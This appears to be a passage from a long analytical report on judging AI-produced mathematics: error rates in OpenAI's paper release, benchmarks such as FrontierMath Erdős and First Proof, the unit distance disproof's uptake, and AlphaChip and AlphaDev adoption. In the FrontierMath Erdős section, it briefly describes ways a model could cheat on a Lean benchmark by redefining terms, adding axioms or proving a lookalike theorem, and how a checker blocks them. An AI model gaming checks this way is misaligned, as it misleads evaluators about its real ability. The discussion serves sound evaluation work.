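Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted, and fully solved about 6%. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. A success rate depends on the difficulty of the problems as much as on the solver, so the drop does not mean that the model got worse. To interpret the 9%, readers need to know which 3,600 or so problems the model failed on, and whether OpenAI chose the full set before it knew what the model could solve.

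The attempt count also affects how many errors a reader should expect. If the model wrote a convincing but false proof for 1% of the 4,000 problems, about 40 of the 372 announced results would be wrong. Formal proofs remove most of this risk where they exist. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI provided them for the main results of 300 (42%) of the 719 papers that remained after early withdrawals. That is a share of the papers, not of the problems. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions.

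OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also repaired 14 more papers in the first few days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These 17 papers put the error rate at 2.4% or more, and it may be higher because few people could have read much of the release by then. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science and combinatorics papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

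The withdrawals also show a danger in releasing many connected results together. One 62-page paper in the collection addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if a given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other papers from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have about a 73% chance of holding.

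Another paper gives much stronger evidence. It proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of that region. The result has a formal proof, which an outsider has replicated. Leech and colleagues think the formal statement is unlikely to differ from the theorem, because it is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. They call the result's significance unprecedented but suggest that its methods may not be very original. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A result can therefore be new and extremely important even if most of the ideas behind it are old.

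Nobody seems to have published a check of the whole release comparable to DeepMind's final count. In November, Yang-Hui He reported general agreement that the results range from work at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to claims that are wrong. Leech and colleagues say that the papers cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems produced the ranking, so it is weak evidence of importance. It is also unclear whether the 372 results are more like the nine that DeepMind's team once thought were new or the five that were left after further checks. The answer probably differs between famous problems, which experts follow closely, and obscure ones.

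### Do age, prizes and fame show that a problem is hard?

News reports often mention how long a problem has been open. We can compare how long the problems behind the five apparently new results from DeepMind's run were open with the same figure for some of the most celebrated AI results of 2026. For DeepMind's problems, we count from the earliest source the paper cites for each question. The times for the celebrated results come from Yang-Hui He, except for the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939.

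| Problem | Approximate years open | What the solution involved, or why the problem matters |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős 1040, first part | 67 | A simple example |
| Erdős 935, second part | 49 | An argument at the level of a graduate exercise |
| Erdős 1051 | 45 | A slightly non-trivial proof |
| Erdős 652 | 28 | An immediate consequence of published results |
| Erdős 654, one version | 28 | An elementary counterexample |
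| Jacobian conjecture | 87 | On Stephen Smale's list of major problems |
| Unit distance conjecture | 80 | One of Erdős's best-known conjectures |
| Complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | 80 | A question that goes back to Heinz Hopf |
| Existence of a non-sofic group | 30 | A central question in group theory |

The two groups of problems overlap in age. A question that needed only a simple example stayed open more than twice as long as the question about non-sofic groups. These nine problems show that age alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though such a small, selected sample cannot show how strongly the two are related in general.

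An open problem's age is evidence that it is hard only if people have been working on it. Suppose that half of the problems on a list are easy and half are hard. In any year when people work on them, an easy problem has a 10% chance of being solved and a hard one a 1% chance. After 20 years of work, 12% of the easy problems and 82% of the hard ones are still open, so 87% of the remaining problems are hard. If nobody works on any of them, half of the list will still be easy, however old the problems are.

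A prize is a slightly better sign of difficulty. Erdős often offered money for solutions to his problems, as Quanta Magazine notes, and the sum recorded how hard he thought a problem was before anyone had solved it, so hindsight could not affect his estimate. But these were one person's impressions and could be wrong, as his remark about problem 654 suggests. The bounty for the cryptography seeds was for a problem that went unsolved mainly because people had followed a false lead. A prize also attracts attempts, which makes each further year without a solution stronger evidence that the problem is hard.

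Large prizes can also provide evidence about whether a solution is correct, because someone has to approve the payment. An announcement in September 2026 credited AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The proof now has a formal version, but Yang-Hui He lists the result as still to be confirmed and expects the committee's review to take more than a year. Most decisions about an AI system have to be made much sooner than that.

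Experts' ratings of importance do not clearly predict which problems AI will solve either. Epoch AI's contributors rate each open problem in its *FrontierMath* collection before anyone has solved it. By autumn 2026, according to He, AI systems working alone or with people had solved 8 of the 40 problems in the two lower tiers (20%) and 2 of the 9 in the two higher tiers (22%). With so few problems in the higher tiers, the true rate there could plausibly be from 3% to 60%. He sees no pattern so far in which types of problem AI solves. He says the many successes in combinatorics and number theory partly reflect which problems people have chosen to give the models, including those on Bloom's ready-made list.

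A problem's fame is better evidence that a solution is new and significant than that the problem was difficult. If somebody had already settled Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, number theorists would almost certainly know. They have discussed the question long enough to agree on its wording, and many of them want the answer. None of this was true of problem 397. When a listed problem is obscure, an evaluator should therefore start with the literature and the original wording, since the proof is likely to be easier to check. An evaluator can focus mainly on the proof if the problem is famous.

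## What do controlled tests on open problems add?

OpenAI's October release at least included a rough number of attempts. But readers still don't know which problems the model failed on, and Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used to produce them. In a controlled test, the organisers choose the problems and set the budget and rules before testing begins, then publish the failures along with the successes.

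Tao complains that when developers announce successes, they leave out the failures, the cost, the human help and the degree of contamination. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody gives different models the same problems, so it is unclear when models first became able to produce such results or whether one model is better than another.

Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Bloom runs the database of Erdős problems. The rules of their benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, deal with every weakness except contamination. The benchmark limits contamination by using only open problems, which have no known complete solution for a model to copy. A model can still combine published techniques, but human researchers do that too.

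### How FrontierMath Erdős works

In August 2026, Bloom's database listed 652 unsolved problems. Bloom picked the 65 that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting, requiring that a human's solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark states them as 68 conjectures. Mathematicians had worked hard on most of the problems in recent decades. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

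A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so a false conjecture is still a fair task, but Lean's axioms might in principle be too weak to settle a few of the 68 conjectures. Fifty of the formal statements came from Google DeepMind's public library of formalised conjectures. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original questions.

A model could try to cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, by adding the conjecture as an axiom, or by proving a theorem that only looks similar. A program called Comparator guards against all three. It compares the submitted statement and every definition behind it with a trusted copy. It also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof in isolation from the model.

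Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, and the attempt ends after 72 hours or $300 of model use. The model has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. Nobody helps during the attempt, so any proof comes from the model and the published software that runs it.

### Two conjectures out of 68

Epoch AI first tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. The other four, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

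One of Astra's two results was on problem 126, which is about the primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* whole numbers. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √*n*.

The other result disproved the conjecture in problem 74, which is about colouring the points of a network so that linked points always have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite network could need infinitely many colours even if removing very few links from any finite part of it left that part needing only two. Astra proved that three colours are enough for the whole network if the number of links removed grows slowly enough with the size of the part.

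The score of two depends on a later correction. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom's software counted its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that stopped at the supposed $300 limit had really used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted only the solutions that had cost $300 or less. This removed one success, a disproof for problem 1 that had cost $405. No other score changed, because attempts that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with the smaller one. However, the budget display that Astra used during the attempts showed about $140 remaining when Astra had really spent $300, and Astra might have worked differently with the correct figure.

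Two successes in 68 attempts is a rate of 2.9%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 10.2%. As an estimate for a larger pool of similar problems, this interval is probably too narrow, because the 68 conjectures are not independent. Three of them concern the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has one conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three, which is one more than Astra's total.

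Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a resolution costs roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. The interval above implies a range from about $3,000 to $84,000. They think $10,000 may be a modest price for an important open problem, though it excludes what people will spend on understanding the proof.

### What the extra attempts showed

Epoch AI also ran Astra many more times on the same conjectures, with larger budgets and varying software. Together with the official run, these attempts resolved five conjectures and cost over $220,000.

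| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts help to interpret the score, though they don't count towards it. A score of two against zero is weak evidence that one model is better than another. If two equally good models had two successes between them, a given one would have both about a quarter of the time. But Astra later solved problems 74 and 126 in all eight further attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models had made eight attempts at those problems between them, and all had failed. The repeats are therefore much better evidence than the original scores that Astra had an ability the others lacked, even though the software was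 not always the same.

The extra attempts also show why $10,000 is not a good estimate of what the next solution will cost. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 conjectures that it never resolved. Once a model has solved the problems within its reach, spending more on the rest may achieve nothing. Dividing $220,000 by five gives $44,000 per conjecture, but this isn't a good estimate either, because some of the money was spent re-solving the same problems.

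Problem 1 shows how a benchmark score can differ from the value of a model's contribution. It is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, have this property, but so does the set 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Other mathematicians had got the fraction down to about 22%, and Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes. The question dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". This disproof may be the most historically important of the five results, but it adds nothing to the official score because it exceeded the cost limit by $105.

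The September scores soon became a poor guide to what AI could do on these problems. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of the 68 (25%) had solutions by 29 October. That count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it is not comparable with the 3%. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Bloom had fixed his list before that release, so OpenAI could not have chosen those 68 problems to suit its model. A list fixed in advance therefore also helps in judging uncontrolled announcements.

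Published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models. Epoch AI can then drop the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. The remaining problems will be harder on average, so a new model's score on them will not be comparable with Astra's original 3%. The solved problems will still be somewhat informative, since a later model that fails on one Astra solved is presumably weaker than Astra in at least that respect.

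### Answers that a program can check

Epoch AI's earlier collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, does not require Lean. The solution to each of its 50 problems is a concrete object, such as a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was an object of this kind. HorizonMath, a separate benchmark, uses the same idea for roughly 100 problems, most of them unsolved.

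Contributors' advance ratings can help readers judge a solution's significance. Will Brian rated his problem "moderately interesting" and predicted that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal. After AI solved it, Epoch AI reported that he planned to write up the solution for publication. His prediction is better evidence than later praise would be because he made it before the problem was solved.

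Most open problems do not fit this format, because they need a proof about infinitely many cases instead of one example. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results in OpenAI's release. A test limited to checkable objects would therefore miss much of what AI now does in mathematics.

The programs can also accept answers that nobody has proved. For some problems, HorizonMath asks for an exact formula for a number and accepts one that agrees with the known value to many digits. Close agreement can be a coincidence. For example, e^(π√163) matches a whole number to 12 decimal places but is not a whole number. HorizonMath's developers say these formulas are best thought of as conjectures until someone proves them. They also use a language model to reject answers that only write out the digits or tell a computer to search for the number.

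A model fails the task if it proves that the required object does not exist, but the same proof would count as a success on FrontierMath Erdős.

### Running a model on every formal statement

George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems in Google DeepMind's library at the time, rather than choosing among them. The agent resolved nine (2.5%).

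Lean had verified all nine, but how many open problems they settled is less clear. Adamczewski and Bloom trace them to seven numbered problems and consider only four of those unambiguously resolved. The answer to a fifth depends on what "density" means, and the agent settled two readings while a third remains open. It answered two of the three parts of the sixth problem and only a variant of the seventh. DeepMind's count of new results from its 700-problem run fell partly because some solutions were already in the literature, whereas here the only difficulty is matching formal statements to the problems people care about.

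Tsoukalas and colleagues also had AI formalise 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on number patterns, and their system resolved 44 of them (9%). Adamczewski and Bloom call the significance of these conjectures uncertain. Resolving 9% of them is not necessarily a greater achievement than resolving 3% of Bloom's selection, because the conjectures may be less significant.

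### Problems with unpublished solutions

First Proof's problems already have unpublished solutions, so the organisers know that each one is solvable and roughly how long a proof needs to be. Experts referee the proofs, which can be written in ordinary mathematical language.

In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three referees for each. For seven of the ten problems, the referees judged at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system solved six or seven. Tao reports computing costs of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

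A third round in October used ten new problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Wrong answers lost points, so it was better to leave a problem unanswered than to submit an answer that was likely to be wrong. According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, or over $900 for each extra solution. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every submission.

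ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second round, but ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. The 95% confidence interval for a score of seven out of ten is 35% to 93%. The new problems may also have been easier.

First Proof's referees judge whether a solution gives proper credit to earlier work, which Lean cannot check. They found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A reader of a poorly cited proof may think the model invented a technique that it took from a paper. However, a success in First Proof, like Aletheia's, is evidence of the system's ability and not normally a new result. Referees also have to start again for every new system, whereas Comparator can check another thousand proofs with no extra human work.

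### AI systems as referees

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 82 open problems from the literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. The systems had up to 12 hours for each problem, without internet access, and could answer with ordinary proofs. Four AI models, instead of human referees, then judged every solution separately.

On average, the judges rated 14% of Astra's solutions complete, compared with 2% to 7% for the other systems. But Astra's score ranged from 11% to 18% depending on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, passed 15 of Astra's solutions, while two of the Chinese models passed nine each. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most generous judge of both OpenAI models and the strictest judge of the five others. It may favour reasoning like its own, or it may be better at finding real mistakes in the weaker models' work. Human referees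 would have to read the disputed solutions to tell which explanation is right.

AI judges are particularly risky when most solutions are wrong. Suppose 7 of a system's 82 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts all 7 but also 5% of the 75 wrong ones. It would accept about 11 solutions, about four of them wrong. Requiring several judges to agree helps only if they don't all miss the same errors.

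Li and colleagues measure partial progress, which a test that accepts only finished proofs cannot do. Their judges separate easy special cases from advances that remove a central obstacle. With internet access, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max still solved five problems, but its number of substantial partial results rose from 59 to 68. Only two of the five problems were solved both with and without internet access. Some of that change may be due to chance instead of internet access, which is another reason to be cautious about scores from one attempt per problem.

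Astra scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, 14% on OpenProblemBench and 70% in the latest round of First Proof. These scores are compatible because the tests differ in the difficulty of the problems, the form of the answer, the budget and the judge. A percentage quoted as a measure of research ability therefore needs to be accompanied by the name of the test.

### A correct proof may not be new or important

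Lean cannot check whether a statement expresses the intended problem, or whether a result is new or significant, so evaluators need other evidence. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, recommends that they record the whole process, including the tools, computing power, human interventions and later reviews.

Controlled tests can supply most of that record, but they depend on the literature search to establish novelty. Bloom's selection helps because most of his problems are well known, but it does not guarantee that a solution contains a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

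Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture (problem 548) illustrates the difficulty. The conjecture says that a network with enough links must contain every tree (a branching pattern without loops) of a given size. It had been open since 1962, and mathematicians had proved many special cases. Astra's proof of the full conjecture is "surprisingly short and elegant". It counts certain orderings of the network's points in two ways, using methods simple enough to sketch in a paragraph. This might mean that the conjecture was easier than people thought, or that the right way to count was very hard to find, and checking the proof in Lean doesn't show which.

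Checking proofs in Lean also cannot show how many different ideas they contain. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six disproofs for problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and its two for problem 1 use essentially the same one. They consider such judgments subjective and expect them to take time to settle. Bloom considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and mathematicians still have to work out how it relates to the many earlier results on the problem.

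Requiring a formal proof can also make a model look weaker than it is. An AI proof of the result on Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but its later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines prove a deep theorem that the paper could simply cite. On FrontierMath Erdős, a model that found a correct 18-page proof could run out of money while writing it in Lean. Experts could estimate how often this happens by reading the records of a random sample of failed attempts. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a solution to a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians often consider a question nearly closed after such a result.

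Someone still has to choose the problems for the test. Bloom had earlier criticised people for treating his whole database as a benchmark, because its problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and previous effort. He calls his own selection "very personal and subjective". Seven of his 68 conjectures concern one of his favourite subjects, Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. He left out some problems for which Erdős had offered large prizes and included many that had no prize.

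Bloom's list is an expert impression, but a better kind than the quick reactions to Claude Mythos Preview, because he gave his judgement before he knew which problems AI would solve, and anyone can read the list and object to it. A second mathematician could draw up another list from the same 652 problems without seeing Bloom's. If models performed similarly on both, the results would depend less on one person's taste.

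## What does independent uptake prove?

A controlled test can establish that a model proved a listed conjecture, but not that anyone else will want the proof. Use by other people takes longer to observe, but it is the best outcome evidence that a result is significant. The strength of this evidence depends on who uses the result and how much time or money they spend using it.

### What the use costs, and who the users are

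| Kind of uptake | What it costs the user | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | A sentence | Somebody noticed the result | Almost everything |
| Citation | A reference, and perhaps a reading | The result is relevant to a topic | Whether it is correct, and whether the citing work needed it |
| Replication | Days to months of work | The result is correct | Whether anyone has a use for it |
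| Reuse in later work | The new work fails if the old result is wrong | Usefulness, and to some extent correctness | Originality |
| Adoption in a product or practice | Money and reputation, for as long as the use lasts | Practical benefit | Originality, and whether an alternative would have been better |

The order reflects how much a user loses if the result is bad, because people seldom risk much on a result they distrust. It is rough, since a careful replication can take more work than reusing a theorem.

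Uptake is independent if the users share no employer, funding or publicity interest with whoever produced the result. Someone who depends on a developer for free access to its models has at least a mild funding tie to it. An expert whose comments appear in a developer's announcement has some interest in the announcement being well received. A competitor has the opposite interest, so its adoption of a result is especially convincing and its criticism is less convincing. The users also need to be independent of each other, since five papers by one group are closer to one independent use than to five.

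Independent reuse can leave open whether a result is true, because it tests the result only when an error in it would make the new work visibly fail. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the first two papers to follow up OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took the construction as stated and examined what it depends on, without checking the proof.

### How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

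The most thoroughly documented uptake of an AI result concerns a problem that Erdős posed in 1946. If *n* points lie on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. Erdős did better with a square grid, in which some distances occur unusually often. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into one unit. By choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways than 65 is, Erdős made the count grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could reach *n*^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero once *n* is large. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about *n*^(4/3).

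On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version the same month. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that Erdős used a growing grid in one number system, the numbers *a* + *b*i with *a* and *b* whole. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used number systems of higher and higher degree, which behave like grids in more and more dimensions. It showed that some of these systems contain a great many elements of size exactly one. Adding such an element to a grid point gives another point one unit away, and this remains true after the grid is projected onto a plane. The number of these elements grows fast enough to outweigh the losses at the edges of the region.

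The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised it to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Ignoring constant factors, the number of unit distances reaches ten times the number of points at about 10^71 points with Sawin's exponent, whereas the original exponent requires a number of points with more than 10^37 digits. Other people were soon working on the exponent too. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (June 2026) cites a discussion of its value that began on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, the day after OpenAI's announcement.

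### Had people been trying to prove a false statement?

The 80 years that the problem went unanswered may be weaker evidence of its difficulty than they seem. Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it, but the companion paper suggests that most of them were working in the wrong direction. Bloom thinks it likely that people spent most of their effort trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős consistently believed it and nobody had improved on his grid. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. By contrast, a significant majority of the model's reasoning went into attempts to build a counterexample, according to Arul Shankar, who read its reasoning log.

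Belief was one obstacle, and the lack of encouraging early results was another. Jacob Tsimerman looked briefly for a counterexample using number systems of bounded degree and made no progress. He had thought of letting the degree increase but found it "a very scary dynamic". Sawin explains that in any fixed number system, the natural generalisation of Erdős's grid gives only the bound Erdős already had. Somebody who tried a few systems would therefore have seen no sign that more complicated ones helped.

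Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. Hindsight may make her too confident, and Tsimerman warns against calling a finished proof obvious. Nobody recorded how many attempts aimed to prove the statement and how many aimed to disprove it, so these accounts rely on memory. Still, they agree well enough to discount most of the 80 years, because failures to prove a false statement are poor evidence of how hard its counterexample was to find.

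### Who used the idea next

Within days, four mathematicians used number systems of growing degree to disprove another conjecture of Erdős. The sum-product conjecture concerns the sums and products of pairs of numbers from a finite set. It states that the number of different sums or the number of different products is always nearly as large as the square of the set's size. For example, the numbers from 1 to *n* have few sums but many products, and the reverse is true of the powers of two. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, multiply a grid-like set, which has few sums, by a set with few products. In a suitable number system of high degree, the resulting set has far fewer sums and products than the conjecture requires. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

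Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try, and that the proof was almost entirely human, with GPT-5.5 Pro suggesting one short lemma. They needed much less number theory than the unit distance proof had used, so they mainly reused the principle of letting the degree grow. However, two of the four, Bloom and Sawin, had also written the companion paper. Their reuse is good evidence that the idea works elsewhere, but weaker evidence that people with no connection to OpenAI's announcement found it valuable.

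Later users were more independent. Cosmin Pohoata, who is not one of the nine, applied the idea in June in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026). In July, *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (Lee, Pohoata and Zhu, 2026) constructed sets of points in which every fairly large subset contains an isosceles triangle, as Erdős had conjectured in 1980. The same sets settled a newer question about repeated distances. None of the three worked on the companion paper, and their declared funding comes from the Korean and American national science foundations. But Lee's first version came from a session with ChatGPT, so the reuse depended partly on an OpenAI product.

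In October, five months after the announcement, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that the new construction cannot produce counterexamples inside any fixed number system, so the growing degree is essential to it. Their proof required a close understanding of the method.

A citation count would include both papers that reuse a result and papers that draw on it very little. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) cites the unit distance work and also uses number systems of high degree, but notes that they enter its proof "in a very different manner". Someone has to read the passage around each reference to tell reuse from mere citation.

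### Does the reuse tell us more than Gowers's verdict?

Gowers says he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. He adds that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard, but says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI solicited the companion paper, so he was an invited commentator, not an anonymous referee.

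His verdict was nonetheless informative, and it came on the day of the announcement. Other people had checked the proof and the problem was famous, so there was already little doubt that the result was correct and important to its field. The later papers barely change that, but they add evidence that the idea is useful for other problems, which was much less certain in May. Bloom thought some people in the field might be a little disappointed because the counterexample brought no powerful new geometric tools, but he expected it to have a major impact. It did, but Bloom's own paper was part of that impact, so Lee, Pohoata and Zhu's paper and Lemley and Chew's are better evidence for his prediction.

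Gowers's assessment is better evidence about originality than the reuse is. He proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. Here the first hint might be "look for a counterexample", and the next might be to generalise Erdős's grid. He guesses that the series would be fairly short, quite a bit shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about distinct distances. No number of follow-up papers could show how difficult the proof was, because people reuse simple ideas as readily as deep ones.

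Reuse can even obscure whose idea people are using. Wood points out that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. One ingredient is a method for building suitable towers of number systems, developed by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, whose 2021 theorem Lee, Pohoata and Zhu apply directly. Patent courts would call this a problem of nexus, because the model contributed the choice to let the degree grow, but some of the methods that make that choice work came from other people.

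### Google's chips and the outsiders' benchmarks

A company that adopts its own system commits resources to it, but this uptake is not independent. In June 2021 a Google team described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks on a computer chip. It learns by trial and error, adjusting itself to improve a score for each layout. The team wrote that in under six hours it produced layouts at least comparable to those of human experts on all key measures.

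In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defend AlphaChip partly by pointing to its use. Google included 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI processors, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Another team at Google reproduced the published results. These users worked for the same company as the inventors, but Goldie and colleagues reply that Google cares far more about a multi-billion-dollar chip project than about a research paper, and that the chip team took a long time to trust the system. This is a fair point, because the engineers would have suffered from bad layouts. Outside Google, a senior vice-president of the chipmaker MediaTek announced in 2024 that the company had extended AlphaChip to speed up work on its most advanced chips.

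Critics object that none of this shows that AlphaChip is better than other methods. A group including Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, tried to replicate it in 2023 and found that it was no better. Goldie and colleagues replied that the group had skipped the phase in which the system learns from other chips, used one-twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training early and tested on outdated chip technology.

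To address these objections, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues have since repeated their study with the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024. They also ran about ten times as many collection processes as before, doubled the suggested amount of training and added modern chip designs. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, updated to November 2025), they report that human experts and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, still did better overall than reinforcement learning.

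Cheng and colleagues' results for one processor design show why the two sides can disagree so completely. AlphaChip's layout needed 36% more wire than the human one and 22% more than the annealing one. It took 58 hours on eight graphics processors, while annealing took about 10 hours and used none. Yet AlphaChip's layout was clearly better than the human one by the score that AlphaChip optimizes, which they found predicts a finished chip's quality poorly. On an older version of the same design, however, AlphaChip beat annealing on timing.

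The critics also have a stake in the dispute. Kahng was the senior author of an earlier method that Google's paper claimed to beat, and Igor Markov, another prominent critic, had a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated the complaints and upheld the paper in 2024. But Kahng's group has published its designs and scripts, while the data and code behind the *Nature* paper were still not fully available in November 2025. Patrick Madden, another critic, told *Communications of the ACM* that Google could settle the dispute by running the public benchmarks itself.

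Google's adoption is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts were fit for real chips. The claim that they were superior has to be tested against what other methods would have produced on the same blocks, and the comparisons that outsiders can rerun mostly contradict it. Researchers have also taken up the underlying idea. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat placement as a problem of learning by trial and error. Its title suggests that expert level is still a goal five years after Google reported reaching it.

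### Accepted code and ignored code

Software offers cleaner cases of outside adoption. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that found shorter routines for sorting lists of a few items. LLVM, an open-source project with contributors from many companies, accepted the routines into its standard library for C++, a programming language. The code was up to 70% faster on lists of five items, but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000. By accepting the code, the maintainers took responsibility for it. Its use in an enormous number of programs since then is weaker evidence, because most programmers who use the library never chose AlphaDev's routines and don't know they are there.

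Most new code gets no such scrutiny, and more output does not necessarily lead to more use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not keep pace with releases. If total downloads had stayed level, the average release would have had 23% fewer downloads than before.

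This is a good reason not to treat activity as a measure of contribution, but it doesn't show that the additional software was worthless. Users have limited time, so total downloads might hardly change even if every new program were excellent. Some code serves a single company or person and never needs to be downloaded. Downloads also depend on marketing and demand, as sales figures do in patent cases.

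### Delay, fashion and citations by machines

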